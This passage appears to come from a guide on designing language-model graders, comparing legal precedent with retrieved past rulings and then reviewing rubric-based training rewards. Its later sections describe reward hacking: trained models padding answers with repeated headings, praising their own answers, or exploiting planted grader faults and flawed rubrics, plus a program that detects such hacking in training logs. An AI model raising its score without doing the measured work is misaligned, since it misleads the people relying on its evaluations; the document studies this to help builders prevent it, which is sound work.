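Lamond's account explains distinguishing better, but it risks making precedent too weak. A court that dislikes the first trust decision could decide the other way by pointing out that its own case involves land rather than money. Lamond answers that the difference must strengthen the argument against the earlier result. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. The encyclopedia presents Lamond's account more favourably than its rivals, perhaps because Lamond wrote the entry.

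A builder faces the same choice when writing a grader's instructions. Suppose the manager has ruled that the 30 days are counted up to the customer's first message. In the earlier example, the customer wrote in time but then ignored the shop's answer for two months. A grader that treats the ruling as a rule must pass an agent who grants the refund, while one that treats it as a weighing of reasons may fail the agent because of the two months' silence.

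The rule leaves less room for graders to differ, so I would start with it and have an expert write the exceptions. Letting the model decide which differences matter is riskier, because Yao and colleagues' results may mean that models distinguish cases too readily.

### Why follow a ruling that seems wrong

A duty to follow precedent matters most when a court disagrees with an earlier ruling. Schauer's 1987 article *Precedent* is a standard discussion of the reasons for this duty, which include fairness, predictability and efficiency.

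The fairness argument for following precedent is that two people in the same position should get the same result. According to the encyclopedia, however, equality doesn't require a court that wrongly refused one claim to refuse the next. The argument is much stronger when the law allows more than one acceptable answer. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems favour the buyer and others the original owner. Either choice is defensible, but it would be unfair to favour the buyer in one case and the owner in another.

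The jacket case is an example of this second kind, because the shop's policy doesn't cover the shop's own delays. Following the first ruling is fair even to people who would have chosen differently. If a ruling contradicts the written policy, the shop has no reason of fairness to repeat it.

Schauer's more basic objection, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, is that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is useless until someone decides which similarities count, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. In Schauer's view, following precedent means ignoring even some relevant differences for the sake of stability. A pass/fail exam similarly gives an excellent script and a barely adequate one the same grade.

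Predictability is a better argument for following a mistaken ruling. The version preferred in the encyclopedia is based on replicability. Judges make mistakes and disagree, and a practice of following past decisions lets people estimate what a court will do and plan accordingly. This supports following some wrong decisions, but the benefit has to be weighed against the harm each one does. A simpler version, which appeals to people's expectations, is circular, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if courts already do so or have some other good reason to.

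Agents at the shop get this benefit only if they can read the rulings. Rulings hidden from the agents may make the grades more consistent, but they won't help an agent decide whether to grant the next refund.

Precedent can also coordinate judges who will never agree on the merits. Schauer takes this argument from Randy Kozel's book *Settled Versus Right*, which defends precedent as a second-best way for a divided court to stay consistent. Similarly, a ruling that settles an open question gives different grading models the same starting point, if they follow it.

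One argument for following precedent is that it saves judges from having to reconsider every question. *Precedent as Permission* describes precedent as a shortcut to "pretty good legal answers" that works even if judges are free to depart from it, so saving time doesn't by itself justify requiring judges to follow precedent. For a model grader, following precedent mostly saves experts' time, because comparing retrieved cases one by one takes more computing than deciding from scratch.

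### Lasting mistakes and the order of cases

When courts must follow wrong decisions, mistakes stay in force until a court with enough authority overrules them. Following precedent can also make mistakes harder to notice. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, precedent restrains judges with unusual preferences, but it arguably also hides changes in the world, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the decision.

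Courts can at least stop a bad ruling from spreading. The common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, people increasingly found this rule archaic and objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. A ruling is only an analogy for similar cases outside its terms, and courts may reject the analogy if they find its rationale unpersuasive. A similarity search can't make that judgment, so it would retrieve the bad ruling for the nearest cases whether or not they fell within its terms.

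In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway argues that precedent makes the law depend on its own history in three ways. First, each decision makes another of the same kind more likely. Second, the law changes in bursts, and each change has to build on earlier law. Third, the order in which questions reach the courts affects the answers.

In the shop, the third effect could lead the same manager, applying the same policy to the same two customers, to a different rule depending on which case comes first. One customer writes on day 2 and hears nothing until day 31. Another writes just before midnight on day 30, forgets the order number, and sorts it out with the shop the next day. If the manager sees the day-2 customer first, the manager would naturally rule that the first message counts, which also benefits the midnight customer. If the midnight customer comes first, the manager may rule that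 the days run until the shop has everything it needs and replies. Applied strictly, that ruling would deny the day-2 customer a refund.

Courts mostly have to wait for people to bring cases, but the shop's manager can invent five contrasting ones and decide them together before storing any ruling. That should reduce the influence of whichever dispute happens to come first. For courts, Hathaway suggests relaxing *stare decisis* where path dependence is especially harmful.

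### Whether judges follow precedent in experiments

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether precedent affects real judges' decisions. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case, with briefs that focused on one legal issue. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant.

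The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal points but didn't mention the defendant's character. Similarly, when a grader cites a ruling, that doesn't necessarily mean the ruling influenced it. Changing the ruling's label and running the grader again is a better test.

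The sample was small, with about eight judges for each of the four combinations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. A larger study had a similar result. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided an international criminal appeal and chose a prison sentence. Each judge received one of three precedents, ranging from unfavourable to strongly favourable to the defendant. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. Judges from different countries used the documents and wrote their reasons differently, but these differences didn't match the divide between common-law and civil-law countries.

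The larger study used horizontal precedents, so it can't show whether judges would defy a higher court. The sympathy result may not generalize either. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. They found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did.

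Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the law and not with sympathy, the reverse of the judges' pattern.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Like the students' decisions, the model's depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. According to their summary of the work, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

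In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 to decide which jurisdiction's law applied in the car-accident case. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the rules consistently and without a mistake.

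These models readily follow legal rules, but they may not follow every standard a builder supplies. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o often refused to mark answers against a false reference. In the legal cases, the model had to apply a source of law and had no reason to think the source was factually wrong. Retrieved rulings on refunds are more like the legal cases, and DeepSeek followed the labels on near-copies of those rulings even when the labels were wrong.

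### Whether strict rule-following is better judging

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. They say that whether it is may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges should do. According to their summary, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, experienced judges' departures from strict rules may be essential to judging. Knowing when a precedent would produce an unjust result may be a skill judges acquire with practice. In the lecture, Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

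This is a fair warning against treating obedience to precedent as skill, but the war-crimes experiment is weak evidence that the judges used their discretion well. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, and no judge gave it as a reason. An appeals court can't review a reason the judge leaves out. Distinguishing a precedent is easier to defend because the judge has to name the fact that makes the new case different, which others can then dispute.

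The case for unstated discretion is weaker still in grading. An examiner may feel sorry for a candidate, but the mark is supposed to describe the script, so a grader that ignores sympathy is doing what the exam board wants. Rigidity is a problem when a good script takes an approach that no past ruling covers, but an openly recorded exception can deal with that.

### What a grader can borrow from courts

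| In court | In most retrieval systems | What a builder could add |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment contains the question, the ruling and the reasons | The store has only facts and an outcome | The question, the ruling and an expert's reason |
| A higher court's decision prevails | Every retrieved case counts equally | A rank for whoever made the ruling |
| Both sides argue about whether a precedent applies | The grader decides alone | An argument for each side, or a reply from the person being graded |

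Reasons are the easiest feature to adopt. The jacket ruling could have this record:

- **Facts:** The customer wrote on day 28, and the shop granted the refund on day 33.
- **Question:** Do the 30 days run to the customer's first message or to the shop's answer?
- **Ruling:** They run to the first message.
- **Reason:** The customer can't control how quickly the shop answers.
- **Result:** Pass.
- **Decided by:** The support manager.

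When a past ruling includes the question and the reason, a grader can see which facts mattered and has less to guess. An expert should write or approve the reason. Posner warns that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and the judges in the war-crimes experiment give reason for similar caution about people. A model's explanation for an old verdict is therefore a poor basis for new ones.

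The builder should also keep routine decisions separate from rulings that settled an open question. A routine refund decision sets no precedent, much like a court case decided only on its facts. It may still be useful as an illustration, but it shouldn't influence the answer to a question that nobody considered when making it.

Ranking past rulings by who made them would have kept the "fail" labels for the scarf and the coat from outvoting the correct ruling on the boots. In courts, one decision of the highest court outweighs any number of lower-court decisions. Similarly, if the manager had decided the boots case and agents had recorded the other two, code could have let the manager's ruling prevail. A model's own earlier verdicts should rank lowest or stay out of the store.

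Argument between opposing parties is harder to reproduce. A builder can ask one model call for the best case that a ruling applies and another for the best case that it doesn't, then give both to the grader. This may bring out a difference that the grader would have missed. But both calls work from the same record, while the parties to a lawsuit know things the judge doesn't and have a strong incentive to mention them. Letting the agent reply to a provisional fail is closer to what happens in court, because the agent may have information that the record left out, such as that the customer first wrote through another channel.

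A more difficult problem is that a court can choose precedents to suit the result it wants. The Legal Realists, a group of twentieth-century scholars, thought judges often did this. The builder of a model grader can make this harder by hiding the outcomes of retrieved cases until the grader has decided which cases apply. Judges can't easily work this way, because they read a precedent's result along with its reasoning.

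Even with these additions, most retrieval systems would be closer to reasoning by analogy than to *stare decisis*. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, Schauer (2007) explains that a person using an analogy looks for a helpful comparison, while a binding precedent controls the decision even if the judge disagrees with it. Letting code apply the stored result, as in Chen and Zhang's vote, comes closer to binding precedent.

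Code can't give a ruling its authority. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that producing the words of a legal interpretation isn't enough to make it legitimate, and that supporters of using language models to interpret law haven't plausibly explained what else it takes. Judges hold a public office and work within a hierarchy of courts that responds to other courts and to political and social pressure. Posner doubts that anyone could easily reproduce this structure artificially.

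A shop doesn't need most of a court's procedures to grade refund replies, because the manager already has the authority to decide what the refund policy means and the grader only has to apply those decisions. An exam board needs more of them, including a person who can hear a candidate's objection, change the mark and answer for the decision.

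## When a model is trained on the grader's scores

A rubric for measuring finished work can work even if its criteria are only rough signs of quality. For example, agents who explain how to return an item are probably careful in other ways too, so a point for the explanation tends to go to good replies.

That can stop being true if the shop trains a model to write the replies and uses the rubric scores as the reward. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, whether or not they are good. The model might learn to add return instructions to every reply, including refusals, and get the point each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. Prosecutors could similarly influence sentences under the grid by choosing the charge, but a model in training can exploit a rubric it has never seen.

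### From a rubric to a changed model

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a rubric for each training question, using the question and a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four kinds set out in the prompt: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras such as style, and common pitfalls.

The model in training then writes several answers to the question, and a grader scores each one. The grader can judge the criteria separately, with code adding up the weights, or read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. Finally, a training method called GRPO compares the answers with one another:

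advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

This example uses the earlier refund rubric, which has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a 4-point penalty for a false promise. The last two columns show what happens if the grader misses the false promise in reply C.

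| Reply | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets all three criteria | 1.0 | +1.26 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| B: doesn't say when the money will arrive | 0.8 | +0.63 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| C: same as B, plus a false promise | 0.4 | −0.63 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| D: says only when the money will arrive | 0.2 | −1.26 | 0.2 | −1.67 |

A grader's consistent mistakes are more dangerous in training than its random ones. If the grader misses a false promise and scores the reply highly, training makes false promises more likely. One such mistake does little harm among thousands of replies, and random mistakes partly cancel out. But if the grader misses false promises every time, the updates keep pushing the model toward making them.

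Some other faults matter less in training than in measurement. A grader that takes 0.1 off every reply's score produces the same advantages as an accurate one. However, if all the replies to a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Comparing four kinds of reward

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared different grading standards for producing rewards. A model turned web documents into about 102,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four ways on the same questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. The grader scored answers using the question's own rubric, a general rubric with criteria such as accuracy and clarity, similarity to the reference answer, or no guidance.

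| Reward | Average of seven tests | HealthBench | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific rubric | 52.69 | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.32 |
| General rubric | 51.79 | 45.97 | 45.66 | 52.81 |
| No guidance | 49.53 | 44.43 | 34.20 | 52.08 |
| Reference answer | 46.25 | 50.13 | 10.54 | 52.20 |

The overall ranking depends almost entirely on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword. Without IFEval, the four averages are within 0.8 points of each other and the general rubric comes first. Question-specific rubrics can list these instructions, while scoring by similarity to a reference answer rewards matching content even if the answer breaks them.

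On HealthBench, the order is nearly reversed. The reference answer did best, perhaps because good medical answers have to cover particular facts, and the question-specific rubric did worst. For tasks without explicit constraints, this experiment gives little reason to use question-specific rubrics as a reward. However, it involved only one small model, so the smaller differences may not hold elsewhere.

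The model still learned something from the rubrics that it did not learn from the reference answers alone. When Li and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the reference answers, it averaged 49.71, about three points below the model trained with question-specific rubrics.

### When scores rise and quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 updates, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts outside the training data. They had the answers graded by both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much.

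Both scores rose at first. Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and had fallen by update 600, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Claude can be wrong too, but a grader that was only stricter would give lower scores throughout, and its scores wouldn't start falling while the other grader's kept rising. The answers also point to reward hacking. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the length limit.

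*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how reward hacking starts by planting known faults in a grader. The grader scored answers against a rubric, then added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or an answer's praise of itself. The researchers tested four features on two sets of tasks and separately recorded the score without the bonus.

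Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between update 68 and update 478. It tended to start earlier when good answers had the rewarded feature at the beginning of training. Grader faults that reward a feature common in good answers may therefore be the most urgent to fix, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

The hacking harmed the models' real abilities. On a test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7 and training without the fault raised this to 33.3, but the three models that exploited a fault scored between 23.7 and 27.3. But on Arena-Hard, the model that learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without a fault. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's model grader rewards some of the same features. If so, checking a trained model with a second grader can miss a weakness that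 both graders share.

They also built a program that searches training logs for reward hacking by comparing early and late answers. It located the start of the hacking to within 16 updates in five of the six runs and was off by 82 updates in the other. Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step in isolation, both missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results can't be used to estimate how often the program would raise a false alarm.

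### Faults in the rubric

Even a grader that applies its rubric perfectly will reward bad answers if the rubric gives them credit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that call for a firm conclusion the evidence can't support. Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 questions. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it with an honest answer. The rubric failed if the designed answer scored at least as high as the honest one and made claims the evidence didn't support.

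One question was about the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, so it couldn't support any probability. But a model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials showed a lack of effect. An answer designed to score well got 100 out of 100, while the honest answer got 36.

Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult questions, they ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on Qin and colleagues' list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on those 45. The same list determined which answers counted as dishonest, so this result mainly shows that a rubric can separate permitted from prohibited claims when its writer already knows which are which.

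An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced Sonnet 5's failure rate on the difficult questions from 67% to 49%. The drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were smaller and could be due to chance.

The exact rates are uncertain because another model decided which answers were dishonest. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate for one set was 33.3% when Opus 5 made that decision and 75.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. The experiment also used a deliberate attacker instead of training a model, so it shows which rubrics can be exploited, not how often a model would learn to exploit them in training.

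A rubric can also fail by leaving out an important criterion. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. An ordinary model-written rubric rewarded listing them all but had no criterion for whether the task was feasible. In the paper's method, a model writes criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, an expert in the subject and an educator. Training with the combined rubric as the reward led to scores 1.7 points higher on a general test and 3.4 points higher on HealthBench-Hard than training with the best rubric from a single point of view.

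### Using more than one grader

The choice of grader affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with five different graders and the same medical rubrics. The original model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339.

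Training a model on the average of two graders' ratings didn't beat training it on the better grader's ratings alone. The model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ratings scored 0.296, the one trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's scored 0.338, and the one trained on their average scored 0.307. The researchers therefore developed RaRE, which makes two changes to how the ratings are combined.

RaRE gives more weight to a confident grader. It takes the probability that a grader assigned to each rating from one to five, then calculates the expected rating and a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one grader assigns all its probability to four, while another assigns half to one and half to five. The first grader's expected rating is four with a variance of zero, so its weight is 1. The second grader's expected rating is three with a variance of four, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2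 × 3) / 1.2, or about 3.8, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

RaRE also masks an answer if the graders strongly disagree about it. It replaces the answer's score with the average of the other answers' scores, which makes the masked answer's advantage zero. In the medical experiment, RaRE masked answers whose ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, which was about 5% of all answers.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as graders, the full method reached 0.364, better than any single grader. Confidence weighting without masking reached 0.330, and masking without confidence weighting reached only 0.295. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, however, masking alone raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

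These results look fragile. In a smaller test, masking answers with a gap above 30% of the scale gave a score of 0.330, compared with 0.301 for a 25% limit, 0.273 for a 35% limit and 0.314 for no masking. Differences between training runs could partly explain such large swings between neighbouring settings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE's lead over the best single grader was small (0.412 to 0.406) and not statistically significant.

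Masking can't correct a mistake that both graders make, because they don't disagree about it. It can also discard a useful warning. If only one grader flags dangerous medical advice, the model being trained gets no penalty for that answer.

Some faults, such as overly long answers, have simpler remedies. Training with GPT-4o mini alone as the grader increased the average answer length from 1,610 characters to 3,869. Adding a length penalty reduced it to 1,815 and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314 on a sample of 1,000 prompts.

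### Changing the criteria during training

If a criterion earns the same points at every update, training keeps reinforcing any shortcut the model finds for meeting it. Rubric dropout makes the reward less predictable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each update. It scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Yang and colleagues tested dropout on the medical and science questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the late scores averaged over updates 400 to 600:

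| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by update 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training without dropout when the score peaked would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding the peak requires a stronger grader or human experts, so dropout is most useful when a builder can't check the model often.

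Dropping 60% of the medical criteria made the late score slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Repetition makes a requirement less likely to be dropped. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the late scores further.

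Other systems also change the rubric's content. Qin and colleagues mention three from 2026, EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, that adapt the rubric or grader as the model learns. These changes could close a loophole, whereas dropout only reduces how often the model is rewarded for exploiting it, but each new criterion can introduce a new mistake.

### Rewriting the question

Sometimes a rubric is vague because the question is vague. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewrites open-ended questions so that a rubric can state what a good answer must contain. It collects key points from several strong models' answers and builds a specific scenario around one or two of those points. It then compares a strong model's answer with one from the model in training and writes criteria for what the weaker answer lacks.

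One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite changed this to a question about the limit in a named medical guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric. The QUBRIC version described an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high test result. Of its 13 criteria, 10 were met by some sample answers but not others, including one that required the answer to consider natural causes.

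The program also keeps only questions that the model passes 20% to 50% of the time. The criteria contain the knowledge needed for grading wherever possible. In the shop, "says that the 30 days run to the customer's first message" would meet this standard, while "interprets the refund period correctly" would leave the grader to work out the answer. Graders agreed with each other more on criteria that contained the knowledge (average kappa 0.72) than on those that didn't (0.61), although the second figure comes from only 59 judgments.

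On difficult Arena-Hard prompts, this training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions instead lowered it to 68.6. The gap between the reward on training questions and on new ones was 0.07 with the rewritten questions, compared with about 0.3 with the original questions and simple rewrites. The smaller gap suggests that less of what the model learned applied only to the training rubrics.

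After training on tidy scenarios, the model's average score on three other tests, of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, rose from 56.4 to 62.7, though each result comes from a single run. Its score on IFEval fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

### Specific criteria or moving targets

Specific criteria make grading steadier, but they also give the model a clearer target. How much this matters depends on what they specify. If a criterion requires the reply to say that the 30 days run to the customer's first message, a model can hardly meet it without giving the customer useful information. "Has a heading and a summary" is just as easy to check, but a model can meet it without knowing the refund policy. Yang and colleagues blame much of the hacking on general criteria like this one, which appear in many rubrics, so a model can earn points on every question with one habit. A wrong specific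 criterion, such as the one that rewarded 0.0% for ivermectin, is worse still, because a model can meet it only by learning the mistake.

Question-specific criteria can also leave gaps that general ones cover. When Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant, adding criteria for each question made it much more helpful than using general criteria alone. But a version trained only on question-specific criteria sometimes recommended the same product twice or invented product numbers. Using both kinds largely fixed this.

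Changing the criteria reduces the reward from shortcuts but also makes progress harder to measure. If the shop's model averages 0.70 under one rubric and 0.78 under its replacement, the replies may have improved or the new rubric may be easier. Dropout avoids this problem because the grader still checks every criterion, so the program can record the full score while using only part of it as the reward.

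Comparable scores can still be uninformative. In the medical experiment, the 8-billion-parameter models earned about 98% of the available points on the training rubrics with or without dropout, even though the scores Claude gave them on the separate test differed. So a builder needs a fixed test with new questions and a stronger grader whose scores are never used as a reward. The test's rubric can stay the same for months because the model isn't trained to satisfy it. But if the builder uses the test to choose among many versions of the model, the chosen version may be the one that best exploits the test's faults, so experts should read some of that version's answers before the shop uses it.

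## Combining the devices and correcting them over time

Few graders need all four devices. Each one makes the prompt longer and gives the builder something else to keep correct, and they partly replace one another. The choice depends on what makes the work hard to grade:

| What makes grading hard | Device to add | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The question has one right answer, which the grader may not know | Reference answer | How much a customer gets back after a discount |
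| Good work has several separate parts | Rubric | The decision, the return instructions and the payment date |
| The criteria are clear, but the line between two scores isn't | Scored examples | How curt a reply can be before it loses the courtesy point |
| Similar cases keep coming up, but nobody can write a rule that covers them | Retrieved past rulings | Whether shoes with faint marks on the soles count as "unworn" |

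The builder should first use ordinary code for anything it can compute. The builder can then write the rubric or the references, and add scored examples if graders still disagree about the minimum needed for a score. A store of past rulings should come last, because it needs a search program and regular checking. After each step, the builder should regrade the same test items and keep the new device only if the grades become more accurate or consistent.

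Some rulings should eventually become rules. If a dozen rulings on marked soles all depend on whether the marks wipe off, the manager can add that test to the rubric, and the grader no longer has to rely on the search for past rulings.

### When two devices disagree

The search may return a past ruling that conflicts with the rubric. For example, the rubric might count the 30 days up to the customer's first message, while the ruling failed a refund because the shop granted it on day 34.

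The rubric's advantage is that it is a single text that the manager has approved and the agents can read. Correcting it changes the standard for every item at once, while a wrong ruling can go unnoticed among hundreds. The argument for putting rulings first is that someone decided them on real facts, including some that the rubric's author never imagined. They also record habits that written rules leave out, as the moderators' past decisions did in Chen and Zhang's experiment. If the aim is to match a community's own decisions, rulings should probably prevail. But the shop wants its agents to follow a policy, so its rubric should prevail.

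The manager's rulings would come next and settle questions that the rubric leaves open. Routine rulings and scored examples would serve only as illustrations. If a ruling by the manager contradicts the rubric, the manager should amend the rubric at once so that the shop doesn't have two standards. A verified reference answer should decide whether a calculation is right, but in an open-ended task it is only one good answer among several, so the rubric should prevail.

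Stating this order in the prompt doesn't ensure that the grader follows it. Yao and colleagues told their models to decide by applying the written criteria, but the labels on near-copies still moved decisions by tens of points. Code can enforce the order better. The first call gives the grader only the rubric and lets it answer that the rubric doesn't settle the question. The program retrieves past rulings only if the grader gives that answer. This works only if the grader detects gaps in the rubric, so the builder should test it on items that the rubric is known not to settle.

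Human graders need a clear order too. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams held by chat, both authors regraded the same ten exams without seeing the machine's grades. They disagreed partly over whether to average the grades for an exam's portions or use the lowest one, even though the stated policy was to use the lowest.

### Sending doubtful items to people

None of the devices settles every item, so a builder also has to decide which items people should grade. Suppose the shop has 1,000 replies, 800 clear and 200 unclear. The grader is right about 90% of the clear ones and 65% of the unclear ones, which gives 720 + 130 = 850 correct verdicts, or 85%. If people who are right 95% of the time grade the unclear replies instead, the total rises to 720 + 190 = 910, or 91%.

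Most of that gain comes from sending people the unclear replies. If people graded 200 replies picked at random, the total would reach only 87%. If they graded 100 unclear and 100 clear replies, it would reach 88.5%. Even with perfect selection, 80 of the 90 remaining errors would be in replies that looked clear, so the shop should also have people grade a small random sample of the clear-looking replies.

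Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested one way to find unclear items in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They describe their approach as combining a rubric, a few graded answers and referral to a person when the grader is unsure. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each short science answer ten times, and the system kept a grade only if enough runs agreed. The researchers varied the required share from 55% to 95% and tested schemes with two labels (correct or incorrect), three labels and five labels.

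| Labels | Answers graded, loosest setting | Accuracy | Answers graded, strictest setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.2% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

These figures imply that, with either scheme, the model correctly graded roughly half of the answers that the strictest setting removed. With two labels, that is no better than guessing, so it made sense to refer those answers to humans. With five labels, the model correctly graded 53% of the answers removed and 64% of those kept, which is a small difference for so much extra human work.

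Deng and colleagues withheld the uncertain answers but didn't have people grade them. If people had graded them with 95% accuracy, overall accuracy would have been about 83% with two labels and 78% with five, but with five labels people would have had to grade 46% of the answers. The study also can't show what graded examples contribute, because the printed prompts contain a reference answer and a short list of labels but no graded answers.

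Checking for agreement between runs doesn't catch errors that the grader makes every time. Under the strictest setting, which required all ten runs to agree, the model was still wrong about almost a fifth of the two-label answers it graded. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar problem when 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the models were consistent enough to need only one call per essay, but two of those nine had average scores 219 points apart.

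Another signal is the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an inexpensive grader whose confident verdicts stand, while a stronger model decides the rest. But it also reports that on prose without a reference answer, every language-model grader tested was close to chance but still confident.

A builder can use human-graded items to choose the confidence threshold. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests methods that aim for a chosen rate of agreement with people, such as 85%, on the verdicts they keep. These methods assume that higher confidence means a lower risk of disagreement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that this assumption breaks down as the grader chooses among more answers, so a threshold that works for pairs may fail for longer lists.

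A model may be able to grade some criteria of an item while people grade the rest. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested many pairings of a model and a prompt on student responses in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 criteria, at least one pairing passed a statistical test for replacing human raters. Only 42% of pairings passed overall, so a builder has to choose one for each criterion and confirm it on new work. The shop could then have a model check the payment date and a person grade courtesy.

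Referral helps only if the people who receive the items know the standard. Sending the disputed Thai bar essays to one examiner would have produced either the strict or the lenient reading, depending on the examiner. Disputes like this should go to someone with the authority to settle them, who can record the answer as a ruling.

### Why people revise their criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine industry practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a model's output. The model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the results, the practitioners marked some of the results good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched those marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the results, but they also needed to grade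 results to work out their criteria, a problem the researchers named "criteria drift".

The practitioners' criteria drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and they reinterpreted the ones they already had. Two practitioners first failed any result that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted results in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Some changed earlier marks. One twice gave a bad mark just to match earlier ones, which keeps the grades consistent but preserves a standard the person no longer holds.

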